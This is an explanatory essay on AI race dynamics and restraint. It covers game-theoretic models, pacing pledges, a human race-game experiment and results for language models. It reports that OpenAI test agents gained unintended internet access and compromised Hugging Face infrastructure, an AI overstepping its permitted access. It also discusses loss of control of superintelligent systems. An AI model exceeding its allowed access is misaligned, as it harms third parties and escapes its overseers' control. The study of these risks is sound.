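# Restraint in the race to build dangerous AI capabilities

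## What an AI race is and what holding back would mean

An AI race is a competition in which each party gains by reaching a capability before the others and can go faster by taking less care. The parties are the companies that build the most capable AI systems and the governments that back, regulate or fear them. Restraint means choosing not to build, train, use internally, release or apply a capability that one could have. It is unilateral when a company or state holds back without a rival's agreement to do the same. Pacing is a milder form of restraint that slows the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

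Economists studied technological races, in which whoever finishes first gets the largest reward, long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked how such a race affects safety. Testing and securing a system take time, so a company that skimps on them can expect to finish higher, which gives its rivals a reason to skimp too. The argument assumes that finishing first is an advantage, but Askell and colleagues acknowledged that latecomers often do well because they can build on the leader's research and see what the market wants. The argument also assumes that nothing outside the race enforces a minimum level of safety. Drug makers profit from speed too, yet regulators, courts and customers make them bear much of the cost of a dangerous product. AI companies in 2019 faced far weaker pressure of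 that sort.

Competition can also push AI companies to act more responsibly, which Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He admits that a company has more of this influence when it is at the front of the field, and that being in front speeds the whole field up. This is one executive's testimony about his own company, and he agrees that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

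### Who is competing, and how close they are

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Zhipu AI (the GLM models), ByteDance and Tencent. People in the field use "frontier" for the most capable systems at a given time and the few developers who build them.

The US and Chinese governments both have a stake in the AI race. The US restricts China's access to advanced AI chips, and in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a crash programme to reach human-level general AI, modelled on the wartime atomic bomb project (Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). China publishes ambitious plans, which foreign observers often mistake for achievements, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of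 AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a report on simulation games, distinguishes races between companies, between state-backed companies, and directly between states. The type of race affects who can stop it, since a US rule for American firms can end the race among them without changing the race with China.

A lead is the time a follower would need to match the leader's present capability. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from 30 November 2026 in which Amodei wrote that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He had a reason to stress how small the gaps are, since he was explaining how a six-week delay would harm his own company. Still, his estimate of the lead over Chinese models fits other figures from late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's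 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI that put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article also gives an estimate that the gap may be heading toward nine months.

Test scores are harder to interpret. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence finding of 5 October that the best Chinese model trailed by 3 per cent on LiveBench, a broad test of questions and tasks, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Tom's Hardware, by contrast, found Anthropic's best public model at 65 points and the best Chinese one at 47 on the Intelligence Index of the firm Artificial Analysis. The tests contain different tasks, the models had changed between the two comparisons, and Artificial Analysis had recently revised its method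 in a way that slightly lowered the Chinese models' scores. Neither figure measures the gap in time, and a few points on a test that strong models mostly pass may represent many months of work.

The length of the lead limits how long the leader can slow down before someone else overtakes it. How long a lead would be enough is apparently an open question. Qian put the question to people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead over China so that the United States would have time to slow down. None had a clear answer, and Qian inferred from existing policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

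### The capabilities at issue

Three capabilities dominate the argument for restraint, and the evidence is most concrete for cyberattack. In 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had crossed the company's own "critical" threshold. According to the Indian newspaper Business Standard, OpenAI believes that Astra, given the necessary tools and access, could find unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step.

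AI industry leaders have warned about biological weapons. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, wrote in July 2026 that capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of them, and named growing biological risks alongside cyber and nuclear ones. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) listed bioterrorism among the misuses he feared. These statements show what the leaders worry about, but they don't measure how much a model would help someone trying to make a weapon.

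Automated AI research is a different kind of danger because it can speed up the race itself. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. OpenAI says fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening yet. If it did happen, a small lead might grow. Askell and colleagues noted that extremely rapid development would probably widen the gaps between companies until the leader could undermine the rest.

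### Where a developer can hold back

A developer can stop at several points between having an idea and using it against others. It can choose not to pursue a line of research. It can decide not to train a system, or delay the training. It can avoid using a finished model inside the company, especially to build the model's successor. It can withhold the model from the public or release it only to selected customers. Finally, a company or state that has a capability can refrain from using it against others.

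A company can stop at one of these points without stopping at another. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced it had moved the early training of its next model from November to January, paused the general release of new advanced models, and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. But Tech Trenches' critical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, in the month when that training was originally due to start. A rival who watched only product launches would have seen no slowing. The 14-day wait is also partial, because it exempts safety and security work, and Anthropic decides what counts as such work.

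Withholding release also does not prevent harm during internal testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, during an internal test of their hacking ability, had gained unintended internet access and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Business Standard, the agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the test was meant to find the limits of their ability. No customer had access to the test, and no one had chosen Hugging Face as a target.

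Pacing, as Amodei defined it in September, lets training and technical progress continue. Companies take enough time to align their models (make them behave as people intend) and safeguard them against misuse, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He thinks a similar proposal made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He still rejects a complete stop because he thinks it is infeasible, would forgo great benefits, and would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

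### Two games that look alike

Whether restraint can last depends on what each party would do if it expected the others to hold back. A simple game theory model has two parties, A and B, each of which either holds back or races. The numbers in the tables below show how much each party values an outcome, with A's number first. Higher numbers are better.

In the prisoner's dilemma each party does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint.

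| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing earns A 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B reasons in the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium here, meaning the only set of choices from which neither party gains by changing its own choice alone.

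In the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt or trust dilemma, by contrast, a party does worse by racing past a rival who holds back than it would if both held back.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now wants to do whatever B does. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but unfortunately so is mutual racing. Two parties can end up racing just because each suspects the other will.

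Askell and colleagues give a general test. Let p be the probability that A assigns to B holding back. A should hold back if

p × (both hold back) + (1 − p) × (A alone holds back) > p × (A alone races) + (1 − p) × (both race),

where each bracketed phrase stands for A's payoff in that case. With the numbers of the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 1 + 2p and racing is worth 2 + 2p. Racing wins by exactly 1 at every value of p, so even complete trust in B changes nothing. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would change the choice, as would a reward of more than 1 for holding back. In the assurance game the comparison is 1 + 3p against 2 + p, and A should hold back once it is more than half sure of B. Nobody has to pay or punish anyone; what the parties need is confidence in each other. An inspector who merely reports truthfully what B is doing could supply it, whereas in the prisoner's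 dilemma the same report achieves nothing unless somebody attaches a consequence to it. Askell and colleagues add that any change of payoffs or probabilities that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, while the reverse does not hold.

Writers on AI disagree about which table applies. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race between states to superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is an assurance game. In their view, a state has reason to run that race only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage. But a system that powerful would give rivals reason to attack the project before it succeeded, would ruin its builder if the builder lost control of it, and could let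 whoever commanded it overpower the rest of their own state. A government that understood this would prefer not to build the system, as long as its rival didn't either.

Much depends on the proviso. In an example of their own, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that its system escapes control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not, an outcome it regards as equally bad. So it builds. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state needs less confidence in its rival as mutual restraint becomes more valuable relative to mutual racing, so checks on the rival can be far from perfect. The assurance table supports them up to a point. If the value of mutual restraint rises from 4 to 6, A need be only a quarter sure of B. But if mutual restraint stays at 4 and holding back alone is a catastrophe, worth −5 instead of 1, A must be seven-eighths sure. A decisive military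 advantage in a rival's hands is such a catastrophe, so the premise that makes the race dangerous also raises the confidence a state needs before it holds back.

Both parties may also prefer racing together to holding back together. Game theorists call this situation Deadlock, and it leaves no dilemma to solve and no bargain to strike. Whether the parties have this preference depends largely on how dangerous they believe the race to be. In the game used for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always act safely expect 59 points each, while two who never act safely each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Acting safely therefore gives the pair a higher expected score only when the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 per cent.

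Which game describes the race probably depends on the capability. A model that finds software flaws can give its owner an edge without putting the owner in much danger, which resembles the prisoner's dilemma, whereas a system that nobody can control endangers whoever builds it. Public statements do little to show which game a company thinks it is playing. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and the chairman of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's call for more caution, as Business Standard reported. Mutual restraint ranks above mutual racing in both tables, so a company could sincerely welcome a general slowdown in either game. The games differ only in what the company would do once the others had slowed.

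Anyone designing restraint must first work out what kind of race this is. They must then choose a limit that all the rivals can recognise, and find a way to make promises to respect it believable. A party then has to decide whether to slow down before the others do, and how to check that those who claim to follow have really slowed down. The design must also account for copying, which can spread a capability that its first developers withhold, and for rival states, which domestic law cannot bind.

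## Why rivals cut safety: models of a single decision

A developer in a race decides how much testing and security work to do before going ahead, and it can trim that work a little at a time, so it seldom faces a simple choice between going ahead and holding back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this decision. The paper appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016, and several later models build on it.

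In the model, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score finishes first, and only its system matters. That system works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

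A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is what the team loses because the rival won. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

### How a laggard drags down the leader's safety

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by a gap D. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − D. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. So the laggard gains by undercutting when

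s − D > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > D/e.

The leader can prevent this by lowering its own safety to D/e. If D is at least as large as e, the leader can prevent it while staying completely safe.

If e = 0.5, D = 0.2 and both teams start out completely safe, the leader wins and gets 1, while the laggard gets 0.5. The laggard can win the race by dropping its safety to just under 0.8, which raises its expected payoff to almost 0.8. The leader then cuts its own safety slightly to get back in front, the laggard cuts again, and the process repeats. When the leader has reached 0.6, the laggard still gains by undercutting, because it expects about 0.4 from winning and 0.3 from losing. When the leader reaches 0.4, the laggard would get 0.2 either way, so it stops. The leader wins with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. It cannot raise its safety again, because the laggard's safety is now 0.2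 and the laggard would overtake it. The expected payoffs are 0.4 for the leader and 0.2 for the laggard, compared with 1 and 0.5 if both had stayed completely safe.

The laggard never wins in this equilibrium, but its presence creates all the risk. With a longer lead of D = 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.8. Qian found nobody in Washington who could say how large a lead over China would be enough. In the model, the lead must equal e, measured in units of the speed a developer gives up for complete safety, but nobody knows how to measure either quantity for a real developer.

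If the two capabilities are independently and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, small gaps are more common than large ones, and a gap of D has probability density 2(1 − D). The average risk is the integral of (1 − D/e) × 2(1 − D) from D = 0 to D = e, which is e − e²/3. That is 2/3 at e = 1 and 5/12, or about 42 per cent, at e = 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues' formula for any number of teams gives the same two figures.

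Lower enmity therefore means less risk, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models one way to lower it. Under a windfall clause, companies pledge in advance to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI, so each loses less if its rival wins. Suppose both teams in the example pledge half, and each regards money going to good causes as 20 per cent as bad as a disaster. Enmity falls in effect from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. This assumes that the winner keeps its pledge. Bova and colleagues concede that a company with that much money might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings and renege.

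### More rivals and more information

Extra competitors usually raise the risk, because the top two teams are likely to be closer together. When all teams' capabilities are public and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the average risk from 42 to 67 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour merging projects. They found an exception when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take large risks, and in a large field the winner is rarely weak.

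Their more surprising result is about what the teams know. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, and a high µ means that ability decides the race more than corner-cutting does. The table gives the average risk of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
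| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens 1/n of the time with n teams. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(ne). A team that knew it was behind would cut further, because it would seldom have won anyway and so would expect a smaller loss.

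Whether it's safer for teams to know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own depends on µ. A dangerous winner appears only if both teams are weak when capabilities are private, but when capabilities are public, even two strong teams will cut safety if they know they are evenly matched. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak shrinks faster than the chance that they are evenly matched, so making capabilities public becomes more dangerous than keeping them private. Public knowledge can also make a race safer, by showing a team that it is too far behind to gain from cutting safety.

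The rule that the highest score always wins is too harsh, since research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed it. In their model a state that leads by k, after paying for its safety, wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × k)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a lead affects the chance of winning. At m = 0 each side is equally likely to win. At m = 6 a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 per cent of the time, and as m grows without limit the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues. Higher decisiveness generally brings more risk, because a small cut in safety then greatly raises the chance of winning. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. In the paper's main example, with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge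 while m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of secrecy and openness with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of factories turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up the contest. The US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviets had 4. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, publicly demonstrated that the Soviets really were slightly ahead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. Both cases fit the model, but the Americans sped up in both. The paper has only four cases (the other two concern nuclear weapons), all hand-picked, so they cannot test the model.

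It is hard to say where AI stands on this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat an expectation of fast, assured progress as a sign that states believe decisiveness is high. In 2023 they warned against hype about language models, because the experts they cited thought transformative AI was decades away. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that many researchers now expect human-level general AI within a decade. If governments have come to share that expectation, publishing who is ahead has probably become riskier. An inspector's report may reassure a state if it shows that a rival has stopped, but alarm it if the rival has drawn level.

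The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the model so that the loser's safety also affected the risk, both sides took less care, since each bore the full burden of its precautions but got only part of the benefit. This version is closer to real AI development, where OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before anyone had won the race.

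### When a state would rather pause

In all of these models, a disaster is at most as bad as a rival's complete victory, but a state that fears extinction may well consider it worse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), removes this restriction in a model of two states that could build superintelligence. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if there is a disaster. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (a rival's safe win is as good as one's own) to 1 (winner takes all), and C has no upper limit.

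Each state either pauses, which makes its system completely safe, or races, which brings a 15 per cent chance of disaster if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. Racing against a rival that pauses adds 0.15 to a state's position. The chance of winning follows the same curve as before, with σ in place of 1/m, so when σ is large, a small lead does little to raise the chance of winning. The next table gives one state's expected payoffs when the two are evenly matched, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

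| Cost of disaster C | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

At C = 1 the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. At C = 2 the game becomes an assurance game, because a state no longer gains by racing past a rival that has paused. At C = 10 each state does better to pause even if the other races. Roussel and colleagues call these three regions Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. For evenly matched states, the boundaries between them lie at about C = 1.6 and C = 8.9.

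A fourth region, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, since it will probably win anyway and racing only adds danger. The laggard prefers to race, since the pause gives it a chance to overtake. Above 3.6, the laggard also pauses if the frontrunner does. It therefore takes the prospect of a worse disaster to make the laggard pause than to make the frontrunner pause.

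Making victory less valuable shifts the boundaries in favour of pausing. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched states enter the Trust region at C = 0.8 instead of 1.6. Greater uncertainty has an even larger effect. If σ doubles to 0.2, the cost above which both states pause regardless drops from 8.9 to 2.2. In the model's equations, one of the two states always builds superintelligence, so σ measures how far luck decides which one does, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

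The same feature makes the model's "moratorium" milder than it sounds. When both states pause, one of them still ends up with safe superintelligence and the whole winner's advantage, so the pause is closer to slow, perfectly careful development than to a ban. A permanent halt, or a pause that removed only some of the danger, would benefit a state less than the moratorium does in this model.

The value of C is also unknown. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly sense the danger, and point to open letters by scientists, opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Much of their evidence concerns scientists and the public, whereas the game depends on what leaders believe.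 President Trump's proclamation "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted by Rendall and colleagues, is about W.

### Is there a race to win?

In all these models, the race ends with a winner. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would bring "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Anyone who accepts this will set enmity and the winner's advantage close to 1, and will find it hard to trust a rival's promise to wait. Katzke and Futerman report that advocates of racing conclude that a race is inevitable and that hopes of cooperation may be dangerously naive.

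Katzke and Futerman reply that one state could gain such an advantage only if the technology produced a sudden leap, since rivals could keep pace with gradual gains, and only if it could disable a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Both conditions are disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who worry that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, and others, including the political scientist James Fearon, who expect that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. Spies might also eliminate a state's lead before it could be used. Even so, Rendall and colleagues think an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

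An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes the more basic objection that competition in AI has no finish line. It argues that militaries keep accumulating dangerous AI capabilities and that rivals rapidly copy what each other learns. If so, being second is less of a disadvantage than the models assume, and rivals face many decisions rather than one. Ordinary commercial AI looks more like this than like Aschenbrenner's picture. But if AI systems come to speed up their own development, a small lead might become permanent, and no one has yet seen whether that happens. The objection therefore seems sound for most of what AI companies sell, but unproven for AI that speeds up its own development, which is the case that matters most.

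Talk of a race may also help to start one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised this worry in 2018, and because of it Bova and colleagues wrote mostly of "competition" instead. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh called the story of a US–China race for decisive strategic advantage a dangerous fiction that could become self-fulfilling. This can happen in an assurance game, where a state that comes to believe its rival is racing will race too. In the two-team model with public capabilities, persuading both sides that defeat would be a catastrophe, so that e rises from 0.5 to 1, raises the average risk from 42 to 67 per cent even though the technology is unchanged. After Khrushchev's boast, the United States built up its missiles because of a false belief about its rival.

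Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story to technology companies, which have promoted it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent support for his view. It does show that the people spreading the story stood to gain from it, for example through lighter regulation. This is a reason to check their claims, but not proof that they are false.

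Whether they are false depends largely on China, and the evidence about China is thin. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Roussel and colleagues recount that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, draws the opposite conclusion from Alibaba, whose chief executive in September 2025 announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan is not a national project, but it is some evidence. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* reports that advocates of racing more often claim that China would race whatever America did than that racing is worthwhile even if it provokes China. If they are right about China, changing the story Americans tell would not remove the race. How much safety each side gave up would still matter, and that depends on enmity and on the gap between the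 two sides.

### Telling the games apart

The most useful thing to find out about any party is still what it would do if it knew for certain that its rival had stopped. Since nobody can observe that choice in advance, a judge of a proposed arrangement has to infer it from narrower questions:

- How much would the party lose if its rival succeeded safely? Losing some customers to another careful company is a low enmity. Military subjection is a high one.
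- Do the people who decide think a disaster would be worse than that loss, and do they think racing makes one likely? If disaster looks to them no worse than defeat, they have little reason to wait.
- How much speed does the party gain by cutting safety, compared with the distance between it and its rival? If skipping a month of testing cannot close a gap of a year, the laggard has little to gain by skipping it.
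- How surely does a small lead decide the outcome? Where luck or copying can overturn a lead, a cut in safety buys little.

The answers can differ between the two sides. In the Subversion region, a cautious leader faces a laggard that still wants to race, even with evidence that the leader has paused. The laggard will stop only if it stands to gain less by racing or comes to believe a disaster would be worse.

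## When rivals can watch and respond: repeated races and experiments

AI developers train new models every few months, and each time they can look at what their rivals have released and decide again how careful to be. If one developer abandons restraint, its rivals can respond, and a developer that expects a response may decide to stay restrained.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a party scores 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 4 if it races while its rival holds back. Suppose that after each round there is a probability q of another, and that each party holds back until the other races, then races forever, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. If both keep holding back, each expects a total of 3/(1 − q). A party that races instead gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + 2q/(1 − q). Holding back does at least as well whenever q is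 a half or more.

Restraint can last without a treaty or a court if rivals notice breaches, later rounds matter enough, and the injured party is willing to race in response. In a prisoner's dilemma it would be willing to, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. For the same reason, mutual racing is still an equilibrium, so repetition makes restraint possible but not certain.

### Short races and long ones

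The example assumes that abandoning restraint brings a modest gain in one round. If one early breach can decide the whole race, a later response is much less effective. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models both situations.

Two developers race for W rounds, and each plays SAFE or UNSAFE in every round. SAFE costs c and moves a developer forward one step. UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it s steps, where s is more than 1. In each round the two share a benefit b in proportion to their speed, as they might share a market, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize B. A developer that always plays UNSAFE has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that plays UNSAFE half the time has half that probability. Outsiders may also discover unsafe work, in which case the developer responsible earns nothing that round.

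In Han and colleagues' model, developers copy others who are doing better, and occasionally make mistakes or try something new, rather than calculating their best move. Some always act safely, some always act unsafely, and others follow a conditional strategy, starting safe and then copying their rival's last move.

In a short race the prize dwarfs the earnings of any single round, so b and c hardly matter. The payoffs as restated by Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, make the result easy to derive. Two safe developers each earn B/2W per round. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and each earn (1 − p) × sB/2W. Both are therefore better off safe when

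p > 1 − 1/s.

But a developer that plays safe against an unsafe rival gets nothing, while an unsafe developer facing a safe one gets (1 − p) × sB/W. If the rival is equally likely to be either type, playing safe is better only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s),

and this is also roughly where players in the model learn to be safe. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them is what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where developers would all gain from safety but drift into unsafe work. A rule that enforces safety helps them there. Above 0.78 they choose safety anyway, and below 0.33 the rule makes them poorer.

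In a long race the prize is far off, so each round's earnings matter more. Suppose b = 4, c = 1 and outsiders discover unsafe work half the time. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 1.5 × (1 − p), so the pair earns more by being unsafe when p is below a third. But a safe developer earns 1.8 against an unsafe rival, because it takes the whole market whenever the rival is caught, so players learn to be safe. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in this case. The right policy therefore depends on both the length of the race and the risk of disaster.

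That conclusion is based only on the developers' earnings. Han and colleagues report that the results hold when a setback also hits the other developers, but most victims of an engineered pandemic would not be developers. For dangers of that kind, society would want safety at a much lower p than the developers would, so the zone in which regulation helps would be larger than it is in the model.

The conditional strategy makes little difference in a short race, because a developer that was unsafe in the first round is already half a step ahead, and a rival that only matches its speed afterwards never catches up. In a long race where outsiders seldom discover unsafe work, the conditional strategy resists unsafe rivals better than unconditional safety does. The threat to respond in kind is therefore better suited to ordinary commercial competition than to a contest for one decisive prize.

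### A two-player race in numbers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* turned this race into a game that people could play. The game lasts at least five rounds and has a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averages nine rounds. In each round, a player who chooses SAFE moves one step and a player who chooses UNSAFE moves one and a half. Two safe players get 1 each for the round and two unsafe players get 2 each. If only one player is unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6. The player who has gone further at the end wins 100, and tied players get 50 each.

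Only a player who wins or ties for first place can suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback is the maximum risk r multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player was unsafe. The expected payoffs for players who never change their behaviour are as follows.

| Player and rival | Prize | Round earnings | Total | Total after risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 50 | 9 × 1 | 59 | 59 |
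| Safe against unsafe | 0 | 9 × 0.6 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against safe | 100 | 9 × 2.4 | 121.6 | 121.6 × (1 − r) |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 50 | 9 × 2 | 68 | 68 × (1 − r) |

Two safe players are in equilibrium if 59 ≥ 121.6 × (1 − r), which means that r is at least 0.515. Two unsafe players are in equilibrium if 68 × (1 − r) ≥ 5.4, which means that r is at most 0.921. So only racing is stable when r is below 0.515, only safety is stable when r is above 0.921, and both are stable in between.

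The game is a prisoner's dilemma from about r = 0.13, where mutual safety starts to give a higher payoff than mutual racing, up to 0.515, and an assurance game from 0.515 to 0.921. In the assurance game, a player should be safe only if it is sure enough that its rival will be. The threshold is 68 per cent at r = 0.6 and 3 per cent at r = 0.9.

These cutoffs hold only if players cannot change course. Suppose one player is unsafe in the first round and then copies a rival who is always safe. The first player stays half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race with r = 0.9, that player earns 110.4 with a one in ten chance of losing it all, far more than 59. Unconditional safety is therefore never an equilibrium once such a player can enter.

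When the researchers allowed both conditional strategies, racing was the only stable outcome at a maximum risk of 0.1 or 0.6. At 0.9, the stable strategy was to start safe and then copy the rival. This works partly because, under the rules, a player who falls half a step behind cannot win and so cannot suffer a setback. In a real AI race, losing would not protect a player from a disaster that the winner causes.

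### What people did

Between June 2024 and July 2025 the researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for online studies, and 340 completed the game. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company and could see the rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk. The prize was worth £2. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the pair.

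Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60. But from the second round on, players chose UNSAFE about 56 per cent of the time in both conditions, even though the payoff table makes safety far easier to justify at 90. In the 10 per cent condition, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64 per cent. Players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict who would play unsafe.

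The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to match their rivals' moves. In the fullest statistical model, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 for players who had just been safe. A player otherwise equally likely to choose either option would then choose the unsafe one about 65 per cent of the time.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each step behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.3, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent. The estimate is barely significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.11) if the model leaves out the player's own first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect is reversed, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to be unsafe again. The experiment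 is therefore weak evidence that falling behind pushes people to take risks, though it may well do so.

Neither pattern establishes a cause, because an unsafe move both reflects earlier play and changes who is ahead. Every player also had a rival and a prize, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. The players risked only a few pounds of their own winnings and put no one else in danger. The results do support the assumption that people respond to a breach. They usually responded with a breach of their own, which can deter a rival who expects it but lead to further breaches if the rival does not.

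### What language models did

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves, producing 60 records of play for each model. The team included both researchers from the human experiment.

| Player | UNSAFE choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
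| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

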